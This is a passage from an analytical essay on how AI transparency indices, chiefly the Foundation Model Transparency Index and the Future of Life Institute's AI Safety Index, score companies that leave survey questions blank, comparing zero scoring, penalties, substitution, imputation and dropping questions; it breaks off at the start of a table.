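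Even a completed answer can be unreliable. In both 2025 editions, Z.ai answered that it had published and was implementing a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will manage serious risks. Yet in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged the company to publish the framework it had promised. In 2026 Z.ai answered that it had no published framework. It may have misread the options in 2025 or counted a document that FLI did not accept. A tally of completed questions would have given Z.ai the same credit for all three answers.

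A company with few safety staff also does better to describe them without giving a number, unless scorers penalize the omission. After xAI reported four people, anyone could point out how few that was for a company building some of the world's most capable models. In the same edition, OpenAI referred to "multiple teams", which gave critics no number to compare.

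## Scoring a missing answer as zero or with a penalty

Scorers can take away the reward for vagueness by making a missing answer cost something. Zero scoring does this by giving a missing answer the lowest value that any answer could have received. If the lowest possible value of indicator *i* is *m*, company *c* gets

$$x_{c,i}=\begin{cases}\text{the value of its answer} & \text{if it answered}\\ m_i & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

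*m* is 0 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and an F, also worth 0, on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) scale. No answer can score lower than *m*, so a company never loses points by answering.

The FMTI team applies this rule to each of its 100 indicators. FLI has no such rule for individual questions. In 2024 it deducted a fixed amount from the scores of companies that did not take part in its survey, and it now lists participation as one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain.

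### The FMTI's zero for undisclosed information

A company earns the point for an FMTI indicator only if it has published enough to satisfy the indicator's notes, so a company that refuses to disclose its energy use gets the same zero as one that never measured it.

Under the zero rule, a company can earn a point by answering "none" but not by leaving the question blank. In 2024, several developers told the team that they used no human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues list these statements among that year's main gains in transparency, though the companies hadn't necessarily changed how they worked.

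A company can also lose points it once had. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model and how much carbon this had emitted, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. The older figures don't count, which is reasonable for an index of how open companies are about their current flagship models.

The FMTI has no separate penalty for failing to send a report. In 2025, OpenAI sent a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, plus some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions covered rewards for reporting flaws in AI models and the company's policy on keeping and deleting data. Companies that wrote their own reports generally scored considerably higher because they disclosed more.

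### FLI's deduction in 2024

For its first index, the Future of Life Institute described the penalty for non-participation in two different ways. The methods chapter called it "one grade step" in the Transparency and Communications domain, while the grading sheet for reviewers called it "one grade point". A grade point is a whole letter, such as the distance from B to C, and is about three times the usual distance between neighbouring grades.

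FLI probably meant a whole point both times, because it seems to have used "grade step" and "point" for the same thing. It had planned a small bonus for xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) because they were smaller companies, but dropped it. The bonus was a third of a "grade step" in the grading sheet and a third of a "point" in the methods chapter.

It is also unclear which companies FLI penalised. OpenAI clearly qualified for the penalty because it had declined to cooperate, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had replied with links to published material. FLI wrote that the penalty applied to companies that "chose not to engage with the survey", and its grading sheet describes these three companies as "not engaged with targeted questions", which suggests that it penalised them. But the same sheet limits the deduction to companies that "refused to send back our survey", which fits OpenAI better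 than a company that sent links.

The scores suggest that FLI penalised Anthropic by a full point. Anthropic got 1.63 in the domain, behind Zhipu AI on 2.17 and xAI on 2.23, even though reviewers praised Anthropic's communication about risk and criticised xAI for sharing too little about its risk assessments. The 1.63 already includes any deduction, because Anthropic's six published domain scores average to its published overall score. Adding back a full point would put Anthropic at 2.63, ahead of both companies, while adding back 0.3 would leave it at 1.93, still behind them.

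This is suggestive at most. The domain also covered lobbying, and some reviewers may have preferred xAI's record. Its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly supported a California AI safety bill that Anthropic had at first lobbied to weaken.

FLI told reviewers to ignore participation when they chose their grades, so that companies would not be penalized twice for failing to respond. In principle, this made the penalty the same for every company that didn't respond. But a flat deduction doesn't depend on how much a company leaves out. xAI skipped several questions about budgets and staff and received no deduction, and under FLI's wording a company could have avoided it by returning a nearly empty form.

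A deduction also has no effect on a company already at the bottom of the scale. Meta scored 0 in the domain. If every reviewer had given it an F, a deduction for not answering could not have lowered its score.

### Participation as an indicator

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentions no deduction in its 2026 report. That report carries over 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition and adds two, on safety incidents and military use. The survey engagement indicator was therefore already in the December edition, so FLI probably dropped the deduction during 2025.

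The indicator shows only whether FLI received a response. Z.ai, which skipped more than half of the form, has the same entry as OpenAI, which answered at length. Most indicators in the grading sheets come with a paragraph on why they matter, but this one doesn't, so reviewers have no guidance on how much credit to give for a returned form.

The 2026 grades show no obvious reward for returning the survey. Z.ai returned it and received a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return it. The domain has nine other indicators, so returning the survey may have helped Z.ai a little, but nobody outside the panel can tell whether it did.

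This arrangement gives reviewers more freedom than the 2024 penalty did, which makes the effect of a missing survey harder for companies to predict. One reviewer can treat a missing survey as a serious failure of transparency and another can ignore it, so a company deciding whether to spend staff time on the form can't work out what it would gain.

### When reviewers count silence without a rule

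In its 2026 recommendations to xAI, FLI wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. It advised xAI to build one, which assumes that the company had none.

Reviewers had some grounds for this. FLI's grading sheet on Existential Safety includes a count of each company's published research on extreme risks, which Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his project AI Lab Watch and FLI extended to May 2026. xAI's count was zero. FLI had also found no plan for monitoring xAI's models when staff use them internally, no mentoring or grants for outside safety researchers, and no strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. A large safety team would normally produce some work of this kind.

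xAI had reported four safety staff in July 2025, but the sheet's recap of the company's earlier record covers its risk framework and not those staff. The reviewers may have remembered them but not considered four people a meaningful team, or they may have assumed that the team no longer existed.

The reviewers did not draw the same conclusion about every company that didn't return the survey. DeepSeek and Mistral also had no research on FLI's list and no monitoring plan, but FLI's recommendations to them don't mention a missing team. Alibaba Cloud also didn't return the survey, and reviewers raised its grade slightly for having dedicated teams.

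FLI's grading scales make it hard for a reviewer to record that the answer is unknown. On the Existential Safety scale, an F means that a company has no credible strategy and that it lacks safeguards or increases the risk of catastrophe. The other grades also describe the company's strategy, and none of them means that the evidence is too thin to judge. A reviewer who knows almost nothing about a company therefore has to pick a grade that describes its conduct.

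Reviewers disagreed about this when grading Governance and Accountability in 2026. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, while Alibaba Cloud received a D- even though FLI had a documented case of retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault. Alibaba Cloud may have earned credit for something else, but the absence of reported incidents evidently did little to raise the other three companies' grades.

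An index can also record missing information as a negative answer before reviewers see it. In the 2024 sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) entered "No" for xAI in every risk area, from cyberattacks to manipulation, and cited "No risk assessment information available" as its source. A page later, the sheet included xAI's survey answer that it had worked with two outside firms, Surge and Scale, on such tests before release. xAI scored 0 in Risk Assessment, meaning every reviewer gave it an F. In the 2026 sheets, FLI more often wrote that it had found no public plan or strategy, which is more accurate.

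### The economic argument for assuming the worst

A respected economic theory supports reviewers who treat silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out separately in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Both concluded that if a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, buyers should assume the worst when the seller stays silent.

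The argument applies to safety staff only if the company knows its headcount, it may withhold the number but can't lie about it, disclosing the number has no downside in itself, and readers know that the company has it.

Suppose five companies have 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200 safety staff, and none of them publishes its number. Readers can only assume that each has the average, 75. This makes the companies with 100 and 200 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is 25, which gives the company with 50 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 12.5, so the company with 20 publishes too. Only the company with 5 gains nothing by publishing, and readers who understand this will assume that a company that doesn't publish its number has 5 safety staff.

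If all four premises held, the lowest score would be a fair estimate of staffing at a company that didn't answer. Each premise is doubtful to some degree for safety headcounts.

Any large employer can count its staff, but FLI defines safety work loosely, so a company may have several defensible counts of its safety staff and no official one. This makes it harder to answer quickly, but it hardly excuses not answering for years, since a company could give a range or explain whom it counted.

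The premise that companies can't lie is weaker, since FLI doesn't verify the answers. Lying is risky because former employees could expose it, but a company can inflate its reported team size without lying by counting generously. Readers who suspect this will trust every figure less, so a company whose team really is large gains less by publishing its own.

The weakest premise is that disclosure does a company no harm. A list of teams with their sizes helps competitors decide where to recruit. A company that reports 200 people this year and 150 next year will also have to explain the drop. It can't avoid these problems by answering in confidence.

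If publishing a number harms a company, it may stay silent even when its number is better than readers assume. Suppose that publishing harms each of the same five companies as much as if readers thought it had 30 fewer safety staff. The companies with 200 and 100 still publish. The other three average 25, so the company with 50 would raise readers' estimate by only 25 if it published, which is less than the harm. It stays silent, as do the companies with 20 and five. Readers who assumed five for all three would be right about one company and wrong about two. If publishing harms companies with large teams more, because competitors want to hire from them, even the company with the largest team might stay silent.

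Legal and political limits could make answering even harder. Chinese companies are accountable to regulators at home, and in 2024 Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it shared safety assessments and incident reports with the government. A company may report a good deal to its own authorities while telling a foreign nonprofit little. FLI warns that Chinese companies may have made few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. But those expectations don't completely prevent companies from publishing a headcount, since Z.ai has given one three times.

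A change in ownership may also affect whether a company responds. SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, and xAI missed FLI's survey for the first time that spring. The new owner may have had a stricter policy on outside questionnaires, or the person who used to fill in the form may have left. These are guesses, but either would explain the missing response without any change in xAI's safety staff.

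Companies may also decline to answer because they distrust FLI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. A company that expects FLI to present any number as too small has little to gain from supplying one.

The pressure to disclose depends on readers noticing that a company has left out a number it has, and few readers are likely to notice here. The reviewers know the company has the number because they receive the survey answers. Most other readers look at the scorecard, where a row beneath the grades shows only whether each company returned the survey. They would have to go through the tables at the back of the report to learn that FLI had asked for a headcount and that four of the five respondents hadn't given one.

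### The best-rated companies also withheld the number

The three top-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have not given FLI a headcount, so a missing headcount does not imply that a company's team is tiny.

FLI's count of safety research makes it very unlikely that the companies with missing headcounts have no safety researchers. Of the 127 publications on the list, Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, together 90% of the total. Z.ai and xAI, the only companies that have ever given FLI a number, have none. Publications are a crude measure of staffing, but a company needs researchers to produce 46 of them. Scoring every missing headcount as zero and giving credit for every number would put these five companies in nearly the reverse of their likely order.

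A defender of the economic argument could reasonably reply that silence is bad news relative to what readers already expect. Many people assume that Anthropic has a large safety team, so the company would benefit from publishing the team's size only if it were larger than they imagine. Its silence might mean that the team is smaller than people assume.

This reply defends the theory but gives little support for scoring a missing answer as zero. A team can be smaller than its reputation suggests and still be the largest in the industry. A sensible scorer would lower their estimate somewhat, by an amount that depends on everything else the company has published.

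Companies also disclose facts that don't flatter them. In 2026, OpenAI told FLI that it had not tried training GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks before releasing it. Such training is one way to find out how much harm a model could do, but OpenAI explained why it considered other tests sufficient. A reader therefore can't assume that OpenAI leaves questions blank only when the answer is embarrassing.

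### Whether a penalty changes what companies disclose

A penalty could be worth having even if a missing answer is poor evidence about a company's staff. FLI defended its 2024 deduction as an incentive to take part. On this view, the deduction penalizes companies for withholding information, and it is fair as long as they know about it and can avoid it by answering.

It isn't clear whether the companies knew about the deduction. The Future of Life Institute says it told the reviewers but doesn't mention telling the companies, and the survey's introduction doesn't refer to the deduction. If companies found out only when the index appeared in December 2024, the July 2025 survey was the first that the deduction could have influenced.

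Only one more company answered that survey than the first, and the survey was also much shorter. The larger increase came in December 2025, probably after FLI had replaced the deduction with the milder indicator. These responses are consistent with the penalty having had a small effect or none.

Even a successful penalty of this kind would only have led more companies to return the survey. FLI has never penalized companies for leaving out the headcount, and fewer companies provided one even as more returned the survey. Nobody has tried a penalty specific to that question, so it is unknown whether one would get companies to answer it.

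The FMTI provides a longer test, since its zero rule has applied to every indicator from the start. The average score rose in 2024, when companies published new information to earn points. It then fell from 58 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the team had changed many indicators. Half of the companies that had sent reports also stopped doing so in 2025, despite the threat of a zero.

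Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ended up in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to reach a high one. If so, scoring missing answers as zero will push a company to disclose only until it is well above the bottom. The best-rated companies in FLI's index are already well above the bottom, and their headcounts would be the most informative.

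### How CDP marks companies that do not respond

CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, has long faced the same problem with environmental data. It sends companies questionnaires on behalf of investors and large buyers, and grades the responses from A to D-. For years, its rules have reserved the F for companies that don't respond to a request or don't provide enough information to be graded. CDP says an F does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship.

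A weak response to CDP therefore still earns a better grade than no response, so readers can tell the two apart. In FLI's index, an F could mean that reviewers saw poor practices or that they had no evidence to judge. Z.ai returned the 2026 survey and Mistral did not, but both have an F in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability.

CDP also has more leverage than FLI. A company that ignores CDP's questionnaire may disappoint a shareholder or lose standing with a customer, while one that ignores FLI's mostly risks a lower grade and some bad publicity. FLI could copy CDP's separate mark for companies that don't answer, but without similar leverage, the mark probably wouldn't bring in many more answers.

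## Filling in a missing answer from other information

A scorer doesn't have to penalise a blank if the answer is available elsewhere. If OpenAI skipped a question about its whistleblowing policy, for example, FLI's staff could read the policy on the company's website. This is substitution, in which the scorer finds the company's actual answer in another source. In statistical imputation, the scorer has no such source and estimates the answer. A substituted answer may be out of date, but it is still evidence about the company, whereas an imputed answer, such as a peer average, is often mainly evidence about other companies.

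### The reports the FMTI team wrote itself

In 2025 the FMTI team wrote transparency reports for the six companies it scored without a submission: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues searched company websites, code repositories, research papers, reports to regulators and model cards (documents describing a model's properties and limits). They used only information the companies themselves had published. An author who speaks Chinese read the Alibaba and DeepSeek documents that had no English version.

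The team also gave the task to an AI agent, a program that searches and reads sources on its own. The agent ran on Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, one of the six companies under review. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that the researchers had found on eight indicators, but found information that they had missed on 13. The researchers checked the agent's results, because some only looked relevant, and added the useful ones to the reports.

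A weeks-long manual search by specialists therefore missed something on about one indicator in eight. Some finds did not earn a point, but some of the 2023 scores may still have been too low, since the team had no agent that year and relied on companies to point out what it had missed. The agent helped least with the resources that go into a model, where it added information on at most one indicator per company. Companies publish little about these resources, and what they publish is often deep inside long technical documents.

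If neither search found anything, the company got a zero, as it would have for a blank in its own report. Some points were almost impossible to earn through these searches, because they required a statement that few companies would publish unless somebody asked. In 2025, for example, a developer could satisfy certain indicators by stating that it lacked the information and naming the business partner that had it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used.

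All 13 companies could correct their scored reports, whoever had written them. They had a week to send a first response, and many then discussed their scores with the team by e-mail or in meetings. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. Wan and colleagues name two of the six, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as having responded. These two had the highest final scores of the six, 46 and 32, while the other four scored between 14 and 26. Responding may have raised their scores, or more open companies may have been more likely to respond.

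Anthropic's final report also states that the information is proprietary for 27 of the indicators on which the company scored zero. This explanation earned no points, but readers can tell from it that the company chose not to disclose the information and that the team hadn't simply failed to find it.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that they switched from web searches to company reports because searches were expensive and could miss information. They also describe a drawback. In 2023 they had several times found information that satisfied an indicator although the company didn't think so. In 2024 they accepted the companies' own answers, and a blank in a report scored zero even if the answer was on the company's website. Desk research can therefore raise the score even of a company that submits its own report.

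### How FLI fills its grading sheets

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does desk research on every company, so reviewers receive evidence even about those that did not return the survey. FLI prefers the companies' own documents, but unlike the FMTI team it also uses journalism, which can reveal practices that a company would not have reported in a survey.

FLI also reuses evidence from earlier editions. Its 2026 entry on Anthropic's legal structure is labeled "Same as AI Safety Index Summer 2025", and other entries recap an older edition and add news. Reuse is sensible for a company's legal structure, which rarely changes without a public announcement.

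Survey answers go out of date less visibly. When xAI didn't return the 2026 survey, FLI reused its whistleblowing answers from the December 2025 edition and labelled them as such. But xAI's new owner, SpaceX, may have changed the rules for reporting misconduct since then.

Reusing answers can put a company that has stopped responding ahead of one that still responds. In 2026, FLI rated the quality of whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10. xAI, which had stopped responding, received 1.0 for its old answers. Z.ai returned the new survey but skipped the whistleblowing section and received 0.

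Google DeepMind benefited much more. It has no public whistleblowing policy, and in 2026 it skipped the same section by choosing "No changes since last year". FLI still rated Google DeepMind's policy at 5.6, just behind Anthropic's 5.7, and cited the company survey as the source. The answers must come from the only earlier survey Google DeepMind returned, in December 2025. Z.ai also chose "No changes since last year", but presumably it had given no details before either.

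### Why documents can replace some answers but not others

A missing answer about a whistleblowing policy is well suited to being filled in from other information, because the policy already exists in writing and employees need to be able to find it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had no survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, but it found public information about part of each company's arrangements. Anthropic had made a commitment in its safety framework, and Google's parent company had a code of conduct that covered Google DeepMind's staff. Meta had a code of conduct, a reporting hotline and a full policy on harassment. FLI found nothing for DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

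These documents show a company's rules much better than its practice. FLI's 2026 rating combines 29 items, five of which cover how the company runs its whistleblowing system, including staff training, outside audits and statistics on how well the system works. On this group of items, eight of the nine companies scored 0 and Meta scored 2. FLI gives a 0 wherever it has no information, so the eight companies may neglect these things or may just not publish anything about them.

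A document can also address a slightly different question from the one FLI asked. Meta's harassment policy is one of the two sources for its rating, but a company may handle reports about harassment differently from reports about AI safety. For Alibaba Cloud, FLI used a code of ethics that the parent company filed with the US securities regulator in 2014. The code may still apply, but it long predates the company's current AI models.

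Other information can rarely replace a missing safety headcount, even imperfectly. The FMTI's indicator on how a developer organises its staff is looser, but in 2025 only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer satisfied it, and all three had written their own reports. None of the six companies that the team researched itself earned the point. Wan and colleagues use this indicator as their example of information that is unlikely to be public already.

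Counting the names on a company's safety papers wouldn't give a reliable number of safety staff either, because some staff never publish and some authors work at universities.

### Why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher

The seven companies that wrote their own FMTI reports in 2025 averaged about 54, while the six whose reports the FMTI team wrote averaged about 25. Much of the gap comes from IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5, and all four scored lower than Anthropic (46), whose report the team wrote.

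Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies may disclose information in a report that no search could have found, or the companies willing to write one may already be more open. The scores reflect what is public either way, but if the first explanation is right, a company that did not submit a report could have scored much higher by taking part. If the second is right, it would have scored low anyway.

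The best evidence that reports reveal more comes from 2024, when developers published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 of the 58 points in the average score to this information. It accounted for roughly half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer scored, but OpenAI added only one item, a clarification about detecting AI-generated text.

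If reports had also added 14 points in 2025, they would explain about half of that year's 29-point gap. This estimate is rough because the team had changed most of the indicators and made some stricter. The 2024 figure also comes entirely from companies that agreed to report, and companies that refuse may have less information they are willing to add.

Wan and colleagues also point out that on 59% of the indicators about a model's resources, only companies that wrote their own reports scored, compared with 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its distribution and use. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because IBM satisfied every resource indicator. The 59% is therefore the share on which none of the six companies that didn't write reports scored, and it would have been the same if IBM had been the only company to submit one.

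To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues compared companies that wrote reports with those that didn't on six indicators that depend on something a company must already have made public, such as a model's weights or its terms of use. The team could hardly have missed this information, so writing a report should have little effect on a company's score on these indicators. Companies that wrote reports satisfied an average of 4.6 of the six, and the others satisfied 3.5.

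The difference looks small because every company satisfied two of the six indicators, the terms of use and the log of changes to the model. The companies that wrote reports satisfied about 65% of the remaining four, and the others about 38%. This 27-point gap is nearly as large as the gap in overall scores. Four indicators are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the companies that declined to report were less open to begin with. Both explanations are probably partly right.

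Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37, though Mistral had also switched from an openly released model to a closed one. OpenAI and Meta continued to write their own reports, and their scores fell by 14 and 29 points. A company can evidently skip writing its own report and lose few points, at least if it helps the team correct the draft, as Anthropic did.

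### Estimating an answer that nobody can find

Neither index describes statistical imputation in its methods. Imputation would defeat the purpose of the FMTI, because filling in an average would credit a company with disclosures it had not made. FLI could use imputation for facts about companies, such as the size of their safety teams.

The simplest estimate is the peer average. If *R* is the set of companies that gave a number and *x* is the number each gave, a silent company *c* receives

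$$\hat{x}_c=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}x_j$$

A scorer can also reuse the company's previous answer, which amounts to assuming that nothing has changed. A third method is to fit a statistical model to the companies that answered and apply it to those that did not. The model might predict a company's safety headcount from its number of safety papers, *z*:

$$\hat{x}_c=a+b\,z_c$$

Whether such estimates are any good depends on why the answers are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin laid the foundations for this analysis in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Answers are missing at random if, among companies that look the same in the scorer's other data, the chance of a blank does not depend on the missing number itself:

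$$P(\text{blank}\mid x,z)=P(\text{blank}\mid z)$$

Here *z* stands for whatever else the scorer knows about the company. Suppose small companies skip the staffing question more often because nobody has time to answer it. A scorer who knows each company's size can then estimate a missing headcount from the answers of same-sized companies.

But a company may skip the question because its safety team is embarrassingly small for a company of its size. The answer is then missing because of its value, which statisticians call missing not at random, and an estimate based on similar companies will be too high. Scorers can't determine from the answers they have whether this has happened, because they would need the missing numbers to check.

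### How a peer average rewards silence

Suppose four companies report safety teams of 40, 60, 80 and 100 people, and a fifth, whose team has ten, leaves the question blank. An index that fills the blank with the peer average credits the fifth company with 70 people, seven times its real number, so the company would do worse by answering honestly.

The companies with 40 and 60 people would then also do better to stay silent. Once they did, the average of the remaining two would be 90, so the company with 80 would gain by staying silent too. Only the company with 100 would still report, and the scorer would credit all five with 100. This is the reverse of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, in which only the worst company stays silent.

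Times Higher Education, a British magazine that ranks universities, has used a lower estimate to limit this problem. According to the methodology of its World University Rankings in the late 2010s, when a university did not provide a figure, the magazine entered the 25th percentile of the figures it had for that indicator, a value higher than about a quarter of them. It wanted neither to punish universities with a zero nor to reward them for withholding data. Such gaps were rare and affected only indicators with a low weight.

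In the example, this rule would credit the silent company with about 55 people, which is better than 70 but still far more than ten. Using a low percentile reduces but does not remove the reward for hiding a very bad number, so the rule works best when most blanks are oversights.

### Why the published headcounts can't support an estimate

The companies that withhold their headcounts from FLI probably include those with the largest safety teams, so a peer average would make some of them look worse than they are. The average would also be unstable, because only one company gave a number in each of the last three editions. Each company that didn't answer would have been assigned four safety staff in July 2025, based on xAI's answer. The figure would have been about 25 in December 2025, the middle of Z.ai's range, and about ten in July 2026, again based on Z.ai's answer. The estimate for Anthropic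 would have risen sixfold and then fallen by more than half within a year, without any new information about Anthropic.

Scorers cannot reuse previous answers for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which have never given FLI a number. Where a previous answer exists, reusing it may be inaccurate. Z.ai refused to answer in July 2025, and a scorer who reused its 2024 figure would have credited it with about twice the number it reported five months later.

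A model based on safety papers fails for a more basic reason. To estimate how many extra staff go with each extra paper, a scorer needs headcounts from companies with different numbers of papers. Only Z.ai and xAI have given headcounts, and both have zero safety papers, so the scorer can't calculate the slope *b*. One headcount from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would make the calculation possible, but an estimate based on so few companies would still be little better than a guess.

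## Leaving the question or the company out

If index makers can neither find nor estimate a missing answer, they can drop the question, either for the company that skipped it or for every company. They can also drop a company that sent nothing. When they drop a question, the index no longer shows what companies withheld on that subject. Dropping a company removes everything about it from the index, and the average then describes only the companies that remain.

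### Dropping a question for one company

According to Bommasani and colleagues, several developers asked the FMTI team in 2024 to mark certain indicators "Not Applicable" because of their business model. The team's yes-or-no scoring didn't allow this. Some of the requests may have been fair, since a developer that sells through other firms often can't see how people use its model.

But granting them would have rewarded companies for withholding information. If the team had dropped the 27 indicators for which Anthropic's 2025 report described the information as proprietary, Anthropic would have scored 46 out of 73, or 63%, instead of 46 out of 100, without disclosing anything more.

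The same thing happens with any average. Suppose a company averages *T* on all its other questions and would get *x* on this one. With *k* questions in total, answering lowers its average whenever *x* is below *T*:

$$\frac{(k-1)\,T+x}{k}<T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x<T$$

A company that knows its weak points could therefore raise its score by skipping them. The FMTI prevents this by always dividing by 100.

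### Safety staff and money in the AI Safety Index

If a question is dropped for every company, none of them gains an advantage by skipping it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does this with safety resourcing. None of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition of its index measures the number of safety staff, the safety budget or the computing power set aside for safety. FLI asks for a headcount in its survey, but a company gets no credit just for giving a number and loses none by leaving the answer blank.

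Such an indicator would fit best in the Existential Safety domain, whose four indicators cover a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. FLI mentions resources when it explains why the strategy indicator matters. But the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI under that indicator describe research plans and promises to pause development, with no staff count or internal budget. The only sum of money in them is the $7.5 million OpenAI committed to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute.

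Funding also counts under the fourth indicator, but again only when it supports outsiders. A company could therefore get credit for a grant to a university but not for tripling its own safety team, unless the new staff produced something reviewers could see.

The indicators leave out staff, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received credit in their grades for their dedicated safety teams. Without an indicator, reviewers had no common standard for how much a safety team should count.

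A staffing indicator would have a modest effect on the overall grade. If FLI added one to Existential Safety and reviewers weighted the resulting five indicators equally, it would make up a fifth of the domain score and a thirtieth of the overall score. For a company with a zero in the domain, an A for staffing would raise the domain score to 0.8, a D-, and the overall score by 0.13, less than half an ordinary grade step. The omission matters more to readers, who can't compare companies on staffing at all.

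### FLI's reasons, and the case against them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, so it designed its indicators around what companies disclose and focused on subjects where it could identify meaningful differences between them. For example, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead of how much they spend on cybersecurity. FLI acknowledges that its indicators cover only some of the important practices and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

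FLI could reasonably drop the headcount question. With a number from only one company in nine, a staffing indicator would mainly separate the company that answered from those that didn't. Reviewers would have to guess the other eight headcounts, and a wrong guess could rank a company with hundreds of safety researchers below one with ten.

But FLI doesn't apply its test consistently. One of its indicators covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. No company had run one on the flagship model that FLI assessed, so the indicator couldn't distinguish between the companies in 2026. Keeping it, however, allowed FLI to report an industry-wide gap.

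The FMTI also keeps such questions. No company in the 2025 edition disclosed how much the data used to train its model overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it, so every company lost one point and the ranking did not change.

FLI could reply that uplift trials are different because a company that runs one has good reason to publish it. Silence is therefore decent evidence that no trial took place, but it is little evidence of how many staff a company has. This is a good argument against grading companies on team size. It doesn't rule out an indicator in the Information Sharing domain, where FLI already grades openness itself, such as whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots. Reviewers could treat a blank there as a failure to disclose, without guessing the number of staff.

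The main objection to dropping a question is that companies can then withhold the answer without lowering their scores. They have no reason to become more open about it, and the index leaves out the facts they guard most closely. FLI chose the 37 indicators partly for what companies were willing to reveal, but a reader of the scorecard could easily assume that the indicators cover whatever matters most.

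Companies may disclose information even on a guarded subject when asked. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing showing that they were protecting their model weights. The 2025 FMTI included an indicator on measures against model theft, which eight of its 13 companies satisfied. Some did so with information they disclosed because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. The two counts cover different companies, and describing security measures is easier than publishing a budget. Still, FLI may be giving up too early on subjects that companies rarely discuss.

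The FMTI team has dropped unanswered questions too. In 2024, no developer scored on any of four indicators about its model's impact, including which market sectors and individuals the model affected. For 2025, the team kept only one earlier indicator in the impact section and asked mostly about the products that use a model and their users. The average impact score rose from 15% to 29% while the overall average fell steeply, but companies may have been no more open than before about how their models affect society.

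### The developers missing from the 2024 index

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues scored only companies that submitted a report. They asked 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI for one, received none, and left all five out. They had scored two of the five in 2023, when Cohere was close to the average and Inflection was well below it.

How much this distorted the average depends on how many companies the team left out and how different they were. If the team approached *n* companies and left out *m* of them, the published average differs from the average for all *n* by

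$$\bar S_{\text{scored}}-\bar S_{\text{all}}=\frac{m}{n}\left(\bar S_{\text{scored}}-\bar S_{\text{omitted}}\right)$$

The 14 companies the team scored averaged 57.9. If the other five had averaged 25, as the companies without their own reports did in 2025, the average for all 19 would have been about 49. If all five had scored zero, it would have been about 43. The published figure of 58 was therefore probably too high for all 19, though nobody knows by how much.

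The omissions had little effect on the reported improvement since 2023. The average score rose by 21 points overall and by 19 points among the eight developers that the team scored in both editions.

xAI is the only one of the five with a later score. In 2025 it tied with Midjourney for last place with 14 points. A different model and different indicators make this weak evidence about what xAI would have scored a year earlier, but it does suggest that the 2024 rule let at least one very closed company avoid a bad result.

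The team kept part of the rule in 2025. It made exceptions for six companies it considered important, either because they were at the technical frontier or because they represented China, Europe or image models, and left out the others. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to report. Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) didn't respond, though Zhipu has answered every FLI survey. Wan and colleagues count ten such companies but name only these nine.

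Some of the companies that declined gave a reason. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers. That argument is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

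In 2025, the FMTI team rewrote most of the indicators and scored a different group of companies, including some that had sent no report. The fall in the average score from 57.93 to 40.69 therefore does not by itself mean that transparency declined.

Nine companies have a score in both years, so the table can separate changes in their scores from changes in the list of companies. It starts with the 2024 average, removes the five companies that were not in the 2025 edition, updates the other nine to their 2025 scores, and then adds the four newcomers.

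| Companies included | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 57.9 | – |
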